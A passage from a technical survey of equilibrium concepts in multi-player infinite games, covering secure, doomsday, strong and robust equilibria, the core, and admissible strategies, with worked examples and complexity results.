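In W₁₁, the players follow the play on which both win. If player 1 leaves it, the new state cannot lie in W₁₀, because then she would already have had a strongly winning strategy before leaving. Player 2 therefore still has a retaliating strategy and switches to it, so player 1 can win only if player 2 also wins.

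In W₀₀, neither player can force a win, because if player 1 could, player 2 would answer with a retaliating strategy, both would win, and the state would belong to W₁₁. Each player can therefore keep the other from winning, and if both do, the result is a secure equilibrium like profile A.

No state has two incomparable best secure equilibrium payoffs. If player 1 has a strongly winning strategy, she can switch to it from any profile and get (1, 0), her favourite payoff, so no other payoff is secure. Conversely, (1, 0) is secure only if her strategy is strongly winning, since player 2 has already lost and would switch to any strategy that made her lose too. The same holds for (0, 1) with the players swapped. Two different payoffs can therefore both be secure at the same state only if they are (0, 0) and (1, 1), as in the channel game, and both players prefer (1, 1).

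Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) use the sale of a house as an example in *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games*. Alice decides whether to transfer her house to Bob, and then Bob decides whether to pay. Alice wins if she gets the money, and Bob wins if he gets the house. It is a Nash equilibrium for Alice to transfer the house and for Bob to pay if and only if she does. However, once Bob owns the house he has a strongly winning strategy, which is not to pay, so every play on which both win passes through W₀₁. In the only secure equilibrium, Alice keeps the house and Bob never pays.

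A better protocol adds a last step in which Alice can cancel the exchange through a trusted third party. If Bob does not pay, she cancels, and he loses the house. If she cancels after he has paid, she loses the money. Both can now win in a secure equilibrium.

Computing the sets requires solving two zero-sum games, with the goals φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ and φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁, and searching once for a path. With LTL goals the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria. With parity goals it is in coNP.

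Even simple goals can require memory. Suppose player 1 moves a token and wants it to visit a state a, while player 2 wants it never to visit a state b. To win and make player 2 lose, player 1 must move the token to both a and b, so a strategy that always chooses the same one of these states is not enough.

### Simultaneous moves and more players

The argument for existence relies on players taking turns. Suppose two players each decide simultaneously whether to press a button. A lamp lights if at least one presses, and a bell rings only if both do. Player 1 wants the lamp and player 2 wants the bell.

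- If both press, player 1 can let go. The lamp stays lit and the bell falls silent.
- If only player 2 presses, he can let go as well. He has already lost, and now the lamp goes out.
- If neither presses, player 1 gains by pressing.
- If only player 1 presses, player 2 gains by pressing too.

The outcome in which both players press is a Nash equilibrium, but the game has no secure equilibrium in pure strategies. The argument that the best secure payoff is unique does not require the players to take turns, so a concurrent game with two players and win-or-lose payoffs has at most one such payoff. Uniqueness can fail when payoffs are numerical. Chatterjee and colleagues give a simultaneous game in which the payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both secure.

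In the channel game, we can find a secure equilibrium directly. Whenever one device departs from the schedule, the other still has a retaliating strategy, because it can always send.

With three or more players, harming one may help another. De Pril, Flesch and colleagues (2014), in *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information*, separate two definitions that earlier work had treated as equivalent:

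- A Nash equilibrium is secure if no player can keep her payoff while making at least one other player worse off and nobody better off.
- It is strongly secure if no player can keep her payoff while making anybody worse off.

Suppose player 1 always wins and chooses whether player 2 or player 3 wins with her. Both choices are secure and neither is better for everyone, so the best secure payoff is no longer unique. Neither choice is strongly secure, because she can harm the player she chose by switching to the other.

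De Pril and colleagues prove that every turn-based game with omega-regular objectives and no chance moves has a secure equilibrium, for any number of players. They transform the payoffs so that a Nash equilibrium of the new game is a secure equilibrium of the original. For example, with n players and win-or-lose payoffs v₁, …, vₙ, player i can receive n · v_i minus the sum of the others' payoffs, so that winning is worth more to her than making all the others lose. For games with chance moves, they prove existence when the payoffs are bounded and continuous, such as discounted rewards.

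### Components that somebody may replace

Secure equilibrium can also be interpreted without malice. Suppose two companies each write one component of a system. The company behind component 2 may later release a new version that behaves differently but still meets its specification φ₂. If the program for component 1 is a retaliating strategy, it still meets its specification φ₁ with every such version.

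Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed assume-guarantee synthesis in 2007. The task is to construct two processes that together satisfy φ₁ ∧ φ₂, such that process 1 satisfies φ₂ → φ₁ with every possible partner and process 2 satisfies φ₁ → φ₂ with every possible partner.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two processes that each control an output, pictured here as a lamp. Lamp 1 must light infinitely often but never in two successive steps. Lamp 2 must copy lamp 1 one step later. A program that lights lamp 2 every third step works if lamp 1 always lights one step earlier, but fails if lamp 1 lights every second step. A program that reads lamp 1 and copies it one step later works with every correct partner, so only this program solves the problem.

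Suppose lamp 2 must also never stay dark for two steps in a row. The two processes can still succeed together if lamp 1 lights every second step, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution, because process 1 could light its lamp every third step and still meet its own specification.

Retaliation can be milder than in D. Suppose device 1 repeatedly sends until it has delivered a message, then waits until device 2 has delivered one. Device 2 follows the same rule but begins by waiting. The outcome is the same as in C and D. Each device can deliver only while the other waits, and the other starts to wait again only after delivering a message of its own, so neither can keep delivering forever unless both do. An accidental collision only delays the schedule, whereas in D it ends all deliveries. But if one device breaks down, the other ends up waiting for it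 forever.

*Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) criticizes the usual way of building secure equilibria, which fixes one strategy profile and punishes even the smallest departure from it. In the paper's example, each of two players wants the play to keep returning to a state of her own, and each can move to a dead end where both lose. Under a single secure profile, a harmless detour by either player can be punished by a move to the dead end.

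They compute a new specification for each player instead of a strategy. Let ψ₁ be "player 1 never moves to the dead end", and define ψ₂ in the same way for player 2. The new specifications are

φ′₁ = ψ₁ ∧ (ψ₂ → φ₁) and φ′₂ = ψ₂ ∧ (ψ₁ → φ₂).

Each player has a strategy that guarantees her new specification whatever the other does, and any pair of such strategies is a secure equilibrium. Both players win because both avoid the dead end. If player 2 changes his strategy and player 1 then loses, ψ₂ must have failed, so player 2 has moved to the dead end and lost too. The new specifications also allow every play on which both win.

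For games with any number of players, the method computes for each player a restriction that she can keep on her own. The restriction allows every play on which everybody wins, and it leaves the others able to bring about such a play. The method then adds these restrictions and repeats the computation until they are strong enough, which may never happen. A second version, for parity objectives, always stops in exponential time but misses some solutions. Nayak and Schmuck argue that a designer who builds all the components no longer needs a punishment mechanism.

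### Doomsday equilibrium

The definition of secure equilibrium covers only deviations by one player at a time. Suppose two players can pull a heavy lever together and make a third player lose, while still winning themselves. If nobody touches the lever, everybody wins. This plan is a secure equilibrium because no player can move the lever alone, but it does not protect the third player from the other two.

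Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues call a profile a doomsday equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions:

1. Its outcome meets the objective of every player.
2. For every player i, whatever the other players do, if player i keeps to her strategy and loses, then everybody loses.

In a doomsday equilibrium, a group that makes an outsider lose also makes all its own members lose. With two players, doomsday equilibria are the secure equilibria in which both win.

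Profile D qualifies because, after a wrong state, a device that keeps to its strategy sends forever and the other never delivers again. A and B fail because someone loses in the outcome, and C fails because either device can always send. A profile of three devices that take turns and send forever after a wrong state also qualifies, because one device that keeps to its strategy stops the other two from delivering.

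One can find a doomsday equilibrium in a turn-based game with prefix-independent objectives by computing, for each player i, the set R_i of states from which she alone can guarantee "I win or everybody loses". A doomsday equilibrium exists if and only if some play on which everyone wins stays inside every R_i.

| Objective | Players see the whole state | Players see only part of it |
|---|---|---|
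| Reachability, Büchi, co-Büchi | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE | EXPTIME-complete |

The existence of a doomsday equilibrium is easy to decide for reachability objectives, although the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete. In the bus example, the hard part for Nash equilibria was finding a route on which every passenger wins. The passengers cannot punish the driver, who always wins, so a doomsday equilibrium requires every passenger to win on every route. An algorithm can check this one passenger at a time. Safety objectives are harder because a player who has lost may have to force the play through an unsafe state of each other player, and deciding whether a player can force visits to many targets is PSPACE-complete.

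Finding a Nash equilibrium is undecidable when more than two players see only part of the game, because several players with different information may have to punish a deviator together. Doomsday equilibria avoid this difficulty, since each player must be able to retaliate alone against all the others, whatever the others know.

### Strong secure equilibrium

The requirement that every harmed player can make everybody else lose is strong, and Brice proposes a weaker one for protocols between agents who do not trust each other. He starts from fair exchange, the problem in the sale of the house. Without a trusted third party, no protocol can be fair in the usual sense, because some agent can always end up one item ahead.

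Suppose Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine exchange items forever, each acting as the intermediary for the other two. Adélaïde can cheat Barthélémy only if Capucine helps her, and if they cheat him, he stops trading with both of them. Adélaïde is satisfied because she has received an item for nothing, but Capucine has lost a trading partner and gained nothing, so if she is rational, she will refuse to help. This arrangement is not a doomsday equilibrium, because Adélaïde does not lose when Barthélémy stops trading.

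A group has a harmful deviation if its members can jointly change their strategies so that each of them receives at least as much as before and some outsider receives less. A strategy profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no group has a harmful deviation. Every doomsday equilibrium is a strong secure equilibrium, but the plan with the lever is not.

Profiles A and D of the channel game are strong secure equilibria, while B and C are not. A strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if both devices send in odd rounds and wait in even ones, both lose, so neither can harm the other, although each could win by changing its schedule. A profile in which everybody wins is always a Nash equilibrium. Strong equilibrium covers groups that deviate only for their own gain.

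To decide whether a turn-based game has a strong secure equilibrium with payoff vector x whose outcome meets a condition φ, Brice uses the deviator game. Its players are Prover, who tries to show that such an equilibrium exists, and Challenger, who tries to refute her. A position records the current state and the set D of players who have deviated so far. At the start D is empty, and each round has two steps:

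1. Prover proposes a move for the player whose turn it is.
2. Challenger accepts the move or makes a different one. If he makes a different one, that player joins D.

If D stays empty, Prover wins when the play has payoff vector x and satisfies φ. If D becomes nonempty, Challenger wins when every player in D receives at least her payoff in x and some player receives less. D can only grow and contains only players who have deviated, unlike the set of suspects in the suspect game.

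In the house sale without the last step, where Alice cannot cancel, let x = (1, 1). Prover proposes the transfer and then the payment. Challenger accepts the transfer and refuses the payment, so D = {Bob}. Bob has the house and Alice has no money, so Challenger wins. If Alice can cancel, Prover proposes that she do so and wins whether or not Challenger accepts. If Challenger accepts, Bob loses. If Challenger refuses, Alice joins D and has lost, since she was not paid.

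With parity objectives the problem is PSPACE-complete. The deviator game is exponentially large because it has a part for every possible set D of deviators. But D never shrinks, so an algorithm can solve the part for one set at a time and call itself when a new deviator joins. The recursion is at most as deep as the number of players, so polynomial memory is enough.

The lower bound already holds for co-Büchi objectives, by a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas of the form "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ there is an x₃ …". Two players, Solver and Opponent, choose the truth values in turn. Each literal also has its own player, who can end the game with everybody winning if that literal is chosen. If none of them does, Opponent loses and the play cycles through the clauses forever. At each clause Solver picks a literal, and the player of the opposite literal loses. Solver and the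 players of the chosen literals can thus make Opponent lose without losing themselves exactly when every clause contains a chosen literal. A strong secure equilibrium in which everybody wins exists if and only if the formula is false.

With a separate parity automaton for each player, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, but it can be solved in polynomial time when the numbers of players and priorities are fixed. Brice also shows that the two-player problem with parity objectives is at least as hard as solving a zero-sum parity game.

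### When to assume malice

Assuming malice is often reasonable, even though most people and programs do not want others to fail, because it stands in for motives that the objectives leave out. Bob withholds the payment to keep his money, not to hurt Alice, but his objective mentions only the house. If a designer cannot list every small advantage that an agent might seek, it is safer to assume that the agent will take any action that harms others without hurting its own objective.

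The assumption also suits components that others may replace, as in assume-guarantee synthesis, and it covers some faults. Bloem and colleagues point out that external errors occur even in a perfectly implemented system. In a secure profile where everybody wins, a single faulty component cannot make the others fail if it still reaches its own goal.

Assuming that players are malicious can give too pessimistic a prediction of their behaviour. In the example of the two buttons, players who are content once they have won would both press, yet the game has no secure equilibrium. Assuming instead that indifferent players help each other does not always single out a best outcome. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, two players take turns, and each can end the game with a win for the other but not for herself. If indifferent players are kind, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equilibrium payoffs,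 and kindness alone does not determine which player should give the other the win. If they are malicious, neither ever ends the game, and both lose.

Secure equilibrium can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody will give up her own goal to harm someone else. The threat in D would not deter a device whose only purpose is to jam the channel. Brice models such an attacker as a player who always wins, and so can join any harmful group without losing. A fully trusted agent is a player who loses as soon as anyone else loses, so she never takes part in an attack. With such a jammer on the channel, no strong secure equilibrium lets the other devices deliver, because the jammer can block every message by always sending.

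## Strong equilibrium, the core and robust equilibria

Profile A of the channel game is a Nash equilibrium, although both devices would succeed if they switched to C together. The equilibria of the previous section cover groups that deviate to do harm, but groups may also deviate because their members gain.

### When a whole group gains

Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959. A profile σ is a strong equilibrium if no non-empty coalition C of players has a joint strategy σ′_C that gives every member a higher payoff while the players outside C keep their strategies. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

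With win-or-lose goals, a profile fails to be a strong equilibrium exactly when some group of losers could all win by changing their strategies together. Profile A fails, while C and D pass because every player already wins.

B is a strong equilibrium if a joint deviation counts as profitable only when every member gains, because device 1 already wins in B and device 2 cannot gain by deviating alone. If it is enough that one member gains and none loses, B fails, since both devices could switch to C, where device 2 gains and device 1 still wins.

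Definitions differ on which members of a coalition must gain for its deviation to count. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) follows Aumann and requires every member to gain. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) uses the same rule for "t-strong" equilibria, where t is the size of the largest coalition considered, and also covers a stricter "t-resilient" equilibrium.

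The case against B is that device 1 has no reason to refuse the switch, so a tiny favour from device 2 would be enough to bring it about. But the stricter rule can leave a game with no solution. In an example from the previous section, player 1 always wins and chooses whether player 2 or player 3 wins with her. Whoever loses can ask her to switch, and she wins either way, so neither choice is stable under the stricter rule, though both are stable under Aumann's.

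A strong equilibrium may not exist either. As *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) notes, the prisoner's dilemma has none, because both players gain if they switch together from defecting to cooperating. However, a two-player game with win-or-lose goals has a strong equilibrium whenever it has a Nash equilibrium. If the Nash equilibrium is not strong, both players lose in it but could both win by deviating together, and any profile in which both win is strong.

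Three players are enough for a game to have Nash equilibria but no strong equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose players 2 and 3 want to get past a guard, player 1, and can do so only together. If both set out, player 2 picks the left or the right path while the guard, at the same moment, picks one to watch. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to stay at home, since neither can get past alone. This is not a strong equilibrium, because together they could take the path that the guard's strategy leaves unwatched. There is also no pure equilibrium in which both set out, because the choice of paths is then a game of matching pennies.

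*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) describes a general equilibrium notion that considers only coalitions on a given list. It is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains all groups. The designer of a wireless network might list only groups of devices within range of one another.

### The core

The definition of strong equilibrium assumes that players outside a deviating coalition keep their strategies. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, find this implausible when players can cooperate, since the outsiders would respond. They use the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. A coalition has a beneficial deviation from a profile if all its members lose in the profile and they have a joint strategy with which they all win, whatever the outsiders do. The core is the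 set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

If a coalition's joint strategy succeeds against every response, it also succeeds when the outsiders change nothing. Every strong equilibrium is therefore in the core, but the converse is false, as one of their examples shows. In story form, one flatmate decides whether to pay for a pizza while the other simultaneously chooses the topping. The first wants mushrooms and the second wants ham. If the first doesn't pay, there is no pizza and both lose.

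In the profile "pay, mushrooms", the chooser can win by switching to ham if the payer keeps her strategy, so the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium. But the chooser cannot guarantee a win, since the payer might refuse to pay. This profile and the other three are all in the core, because neither flatmate can force a win alone and they cannot both win.

With win-or-lose goals, a profile is in the core if no group of losers can force a win for all its members, so membership depends only on who wins. In the channel game neither device can force a win alone, but together they can ensure that both win, so the core contains every profile except those in which both lose. It includes B, C and D, as well as the profile in which device 1 sends in odd rounds and device 2 never sends, although device 2 could win by sending in even rounds.

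### Finding members of the core

The core is never empty when goals are win-or-lose. Starting from any strategy profile, if some group of losers can force a win for all its members, they switch to a joint strategy that does so. They then win whatever the others do, so they never object again. If another group objects to the new profile, it does the same. Each step secures a win for at least one more player, so the process ends at a profile in the core after at most as many steps as there are players.

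This avoids A-Nash's problem with matching pennies, where every property held vacuously because the game has no equilibrium. The core of that game contains both outcomes, so neither F m nor F d holds in all its members.

The two main decision problems are E-Core, whether a temporal-logic property holds in some member of the core, and A-Core, whether it holds in every member. With LTL goals, both are 2EXPTIME-complete for two or more players, like the corresponding problems for Nash equilibria. The algorithm tries every possible set of winners. For each set, it checks that some play satisfies the property and makes exactly these players win, and that no group of the remaining players can force a win for all its members.

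This condition can be written in ATL*, a temporal logic with an operator for "coalition C has a joint strategy that guarantees φ". Bisimilar games satisfy the same ATL* formulas, so a tool can merge bisimilar states before searching for members of the core. The example of the guard and the two visitors shows how the core differs from Nash equilibrium. Whether the building has one gate or two, the core contains a profile in which nobody gets in, because neither visitor can force his way in alone and they can never both get in.

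### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the pizza example, "pay, mushrooms" is in the core only because the payer might refuse to pay if the chooser switched to ham. Refusing would not help her, since she would get no mushrooms either way. It is also odd that her refusal can depend on the switch, since they act at the same moment. The definition allows this because the outsiders may pick a different response to each strategy of the coalition, as if they knew it in advance.

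The β-core is a variant of the core in which a coalition can adapt its strategy to the outsiders' strategy. Matching pennies has an empty β-core, because the losing player can choose the side of the coin that beats the opponent's strategy.

Gutierrez and colleagues deal with the first problem by proposing the strong core, in which a threat counts only if everyone who won in the original profile still wins after carrying it out. "Pay, mushrooms" is not in the strong core, because once the chooser has switched to ham, the payer can no longer win, however she responds. If nobody won originally, though, every threat counts, so "Don't pay, mushrooms" remains in the strong core even though the payer would do better to pay.

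The strong core is never empty with two or three players but can be empty with four. An exhaustive computer search found a one-round example with 16 joint moves. Exactly two players win after each joint move, but some of the losers can always change their actions so that they win and the original winners cannot both win again without the deviators' help. E-Core and A-Core for the strong core are in 3EXPTIME, one exponential above the bound for the ordinary core, because an algorithm must also look for a response to each deviation that keeps the original winners winning.

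### What binding agreements do

The argument for the core depends on binding agreements. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that people cooperate through contracts and less formal means, and that such agreements let players escape bad equilibria like A. They assume that some mechanism outside the game enforces the agreements, and they do not model it.

In win-or-lose games, a deviating coalition hardly needs contracts, because all its members win after the deviation and none gains by betraying the others. Contracts matter more when a player could gain by breaking the agreement. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* therefore introduces semi-strong equilibrium, which ignores a joint deviation if some member would gain by betraying the coalition. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a semi-strong equilibrium, because each player would betray an agreement to cooperate. With win-or-lose payoffs,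 strong and semi-strong equilibrium are equivalent.

The profile itself depends on the agreement. Unless something binds them, the chooser will pick ham instead of mushrooms, and device 2 will use the even rounds. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023), which applies the core to systems that lose messages at random, likewise assumes binding agreements but stresses that the players remain self-interested. Without enforceable agreements, such players have a reason to deviate from some profiles in the core, so a designer should at least require a Nash equilibrium as well. A strong equilibrium, if the game has one, is both a Nash equilibrium and in the core.

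### When payoffs are averages

Mean-payoff games can model players who care how often something happens, not just whether it keeps happening. Each player's payoff is the long-run average of her rewards, and a coalition has a beneficial deviation if it can guarantee every member more than she gets now.

The core can now be empty. In a three-player example from Gutierrez and colleagues, everyone gets −1 per round in the starting state. The players can move from there to one of three other states, and the play then stays in that state forever.

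| Final state | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3, who can force B |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3, who can force Y |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2, who can force R |

All three players gain by leaving the starting state, but whichever final state they reach, some pair prefers another. If staying at the start gave everyone 1, staying would be in the core, because every pair that could force a move contains a player who would still get only 1. With one or two players, the core is never empty.

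*Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) settled the complexity for finite-memory strategies. The table compares the core with Nash equilibrium. Σ₃ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z", where x, y and z are short and the final check is fast. NP contains the questions that involve only x.

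| Question about a mean-payoff game | Nash equilibrium | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one? | NP-complete | Σ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Does a GR(1) property hold in some member? | NP-complete | Σ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Does an LTL property hold in some member? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For the existence of a core member, x is a payoff vector, y is a coalition together with the higher payoffs it hopes to guarantee, and z is the outsiders' response, which is short because the outsiders need no memory. In the last row, the complexity comes from checking the LTL property on a play. It is lower than with LTL goals because no player has to enforce a temporal-logic formula against the others.

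Testing whether a given profile is in the core is PSPACE-complete, so it appears to be harder than deciding whether the core is empty. A few small strategies can together act as a binary counter, so that their play repeats only after exponentially many rounds. An algorithm must follow the play that far to learn the payoffs, whereas deciding whether the core is empty requires only a payoff vector, not strategies.

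The ATL* method does not carry over directly to average payoffs, because it tries each of the finitely many sets of winners, and average payoffs can take infinitely many values. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds fixed payoff thresholds to ATL*. This logic can express that a coalition beats given payoffs, but testing whether a profile is in the core requires a comparison with that profile's own payoffs.

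### Robust equilibrium

Strong equilibrium and the core concern players who deviate for gain. A network must also cope with devices that malfunction. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, combines the two concerns, using two numbers. A profile is

- k-resilient if, whenever at most k players change their strategies together, none of them gains;
- t-immune if, whenever at most t players change their strategies in any way, nobody else ends up worse off.

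A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune. Resilience is stricter than Aumann's condition because it also rules out joint deviations that benefit one member at another's expense. Brenguier considers groups because one person may control several players, such as a laptop and a phone. Immunity matters because the punishment for deviating may also harm other players, so a single faulty device could block the whole protocol.

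The paper's example is a file server with room for two waiting clients. In one version of the program, the server looks at the second place only when the first is empty. A client can then reconnect as soon as it has received its file, take the first place again and keep the other client waiting forever. This breaks both conditions, since the first client gains and the second suffers. Serving the second place after the first in every cycle prevents this. But if the program does not check who is connecting, a client can still open a second connection and overwrite the other's place. Brenguier therefore favours the version that serves both places in every cycle and checks who is connecting.

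For the channel game, the conditions give these results.

| k | t | Profiles that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 0 | C, D |
| 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | none |

With k = 1 and t = 0, the condition is Nash equilibrium. With k = 2, A and B fail because a joint switch to C would help a losing device. With t = 1, a device that wins must still win if the other sends in every round, which is impossible. Only A passes, because neither device wins in it.

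No other profile of the channel game is (2, 1)-robust either. If a device loses, the pair can switch to C, and if both win, either can jam the other. In any game with n players, a winner in an (n − 1)-immune profile needs a strategy that wins against all the other players, as in the hostile environment of the first section.

*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) adds a form of immunity against players that only crash, which is a weaker fault. In the channel game, if a crashed device falls silent, all four profiles are immune to one crash. Even in D, the surviving device notices a missing message, then sends forever and gets through.

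*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* also uses a stricter definition of robustness, in which k rational players must not gain even if t faulty players join them. Brenguier tests deviations by rational players and by faulty players separately. A strategy profile in which a player could gain only if another player failed at the right moment would pass Brenguier's test for k = t = 1 but not the stricter one.

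To find robust equilibria in pure strategies, Brenguier uses a version of the deviator game from the previous section for simultaneous moves. Eve proposes joint moves, Adam may change them, and D is again the set of players who have deviated. Let p be the payoff vector when Adam changes nothing. Eve must meet these conditions:

- If D has fewer than k players, nobody may get more than in p. Even a player outside D counts, since she could join the coalition without changing her strategy.
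- If D has exactly k players, none of them may get more than in p.
- If D has at most t players, nobody outside D may get less than in p.

With mean-payoff goals, deciding whether a (k, t)-robust equilibrium in pure strategies exists is PSPACE-complete. For randomised strategies without memory, the problem is in EXPSPACE, meaning it can be solved in exponential space. If strategies may use both randomness and memory, the problem is undecidable even for three players with k = 1 and t = 0, where a robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

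The deviator game works for other kinds of goals too, but it assumes that players see each other's actions. If they see only the states, they may not know who belongs to D, as in the channel game with three devices. Strategy logic, which extends LTL with "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", can express the definition of robust equilibrium for LTL goals.

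## Admissible strategies

Every notion so far applies to a whole strategy profile, so each player must rely on what the others will do. Berwanger (2007), in *Admissibility in Infinite Games*, objects that in practice "the strategies of the others are not given". His alternative only excludes strategies that a sensible player would never choose, and does not predict an equilibrium.

### Dominated strategies

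For a player i with objective φ_i, a strategy σ′_i dominates σ_i if two conditions hold:

- Whenever σ_i wins against some strategies of the other players, σ′_i wins against them too.
- Against at least one choice of the others' strategies, σ′_i wins and σ_i loses.

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Dominance compares strategies against everything the other players might do, so player i does not need to predict their behaviour or know their objectives. If she has a winning strategy, her admissible strategies are exactly the winning ones. Otherwise, many strategies usually remain, each better than the rest against some opponents.

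In the channel game, a device that always waits loses whatever the other device does, while a device that always sends wins if the other always waits. Always sending therefore dominates always waiting.

Always sending is admissible. Any other strategy for device 1 has a first point where it waits instead of sending. Suppose device 2 plays so as to reach this point and then waits. If the next state is s1, device 2 keeps waiting, and otherwise it sends forever. Device 1 then delivers forever if it always sends, but the other strategy leads to s0 and never delivers again. The other strategy therefore does not dominate always sending. If both devices always send, they end up in profile A, where both lose.

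Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017), in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games*, give a test for single moves. A state has value 1 for a player if she can force a win from it, −1 if she cannot win even with everybody's help, and 0 otherwise. Move b is at least as good as move a if, whatever the others do in that round,

- b leads to a state with at least as high a value as a does, and
- if both values are 0, the two moves lead to the same state.

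All three states of the channel game have value 0 for both devices, and Send and Wait never lead to the same state. Neither move is ever better than the other, so a device's only possible mistake is to reach a point from which its strategy loses whatever the other device does. A device that sends three times and then waits forever makes this mistake. Profiles A, C and D consist of admissible strategies, but profile B does not, because device 2 always waits in it.

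Some odd strategies are admissible. One is to wait until the other device has delivered a message and then send forever. A device using this strategy can always still succeed, but if both devices use it, they wait for each other forever. Admissible strategies can produce every play of the channel game, if each device follows the play and sends forever once the game departs from it.

### Repeated elimination

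A player who expects the others to avoid dominated strategies can test her own strategies for dominance again, considering only the opposing strategies that remain. She must then also know the others' objectives, and rationality must be common knowledge, meaning that all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on.

The next example retells a game from Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas's *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (2013). Every day, Ben decides whether to kick in Ann's fence, and Ann then decides whether to fell her tree, which would flatten both her fence and Ben's greenhouse. Ann wants her fence to stand forever, and Ben wants the same for his greenhouse.

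1. While her fence stands, Ann loses if she fells the tree, so the first round deletes every strategy that does this. Ben can delete neither option yet, since Ann might be planning to fell the tree unless he kicks the fence.
2. Ben now knows that his greenhouse is safe as long as he leaves the fence alone. If he kicks it, Ann has nothing left to lose and may fell the tree. The second round therefore deletes kicking, and both of them win.

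In infinite games, eliminating dominated strategies can leave a player with none. *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information* (Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be pictured as a courier who may ring a doorbell once. He wins if the resident is already home, but he cannot see whether she is. Ringing one round later wins whenever ringing now does, and also wins if she comes home in between. Never ringing always loses, so every strategy is dominated. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) gives a game that has a Nash equilibrium, but in which a single round of elimination deletes every strategy of one player.

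With numerical payoffs, a player may have no admissible strategy. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a player earns a point for each visit to a certain state, but only if she eventually stops. Every strategy is dominated, because making one more visit before stopping always earns more and never stopping earns nothing.

Berwanger proved that some strategies always survive the repeated elimination of dominated strategies if the players take turns, see the whole history, and either win or lose. This is because in every round, each dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one. If the objectives are also omega-regular, the elimination stops after finitely many rounds.

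We can see why it stops by looking at the values, computed in each round from the strategies that are left. Suppose the objectives are prefix-independent. A value of 1 never changes again, because having fewer opponents cannot spoil a forced win. A value of −1 never changes either, because having fewer helpers cannot rescue a lost cause. With p players and N states, values can therefore change at most pN times. What a round deletes depends only on the values:

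- From a state of value 1, a player must win.
- She must never lower her own value by her own move.
- If the value stays at 0 forever, she must either win or keep passing through states where another player could still help her.

Once the values stop changing, there is soon nothing left to delete.

In the channel game, the second round of elimination deletes nothing. The opponent strategy that justified always sending may wait forever, so it appears to be dominated. But device 2 can instead wait only as long as s1 keeps appearing, and send forever once any other state appears. This strategy is never hopeless, so it survives the first round, and it justifies always sending just as well. The same construction works for every other strategy that survived the first round.

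Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas studied how hard it is to decide whether given players can win and others lose when all players use strategies that survive every round of eliminating dominated strategies. The table compares this with the same question for Nash equilibria in turn-based games.

| Objective | Nash equilibrium | Repeated elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
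| Büchi | in P | in NP ∩ coNP, and in P if parity games are |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Their algorithm for Büchi objectives solves polynomially many parity games. The November 2026 algorithm of Lu, Xiao and Fang, described in the first section, puts parity games in P, so the condition in the table now holds. The safety problem is harder for admissible strategies than for Nash equilibria because the players' behaviour depends on who has already lost, as with Ann and her tree. With n players, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of losers. If the number of players is fixed, the safety problem is P-complete.

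The hardness proof uses the same effect. Eve and Adam take turns choosing the truth values of a formula's variables. Each literal has its own player, who loses if that literal is chosen. For each clause, Eve must then get past the player of one of its literals. A literal player who has not yet lost can save himself only by making Eve lose, so the first round of elimination leaves him only strategies that do so. One who has already lost may let her pass. Eve can therefore win only if every clause contains a chosen literal.

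Deciding whether an LTL formula holds in every outcome of the surviving strategies is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary model checking.

### Winning against sensible opponents

Repeated elimination of dominated strategies describes what players may do, while *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) uses a single round of elimination to build strategies. The goal is a profile (σ_1, …, σ_n) in which every σ_i is admissible and wins against all admissible strategies of the other players.

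In the signing example, the second person can win once the first has signed, so refusing at that point is dominated. The first person can win only by signing, so refusing is dominated for him too. Each therefore wins against every admissible strategy of the other. In turn-based games, an admissible strategy remains admissible from every position it can reach, which rules out non-credible threats like the second person's refusal.

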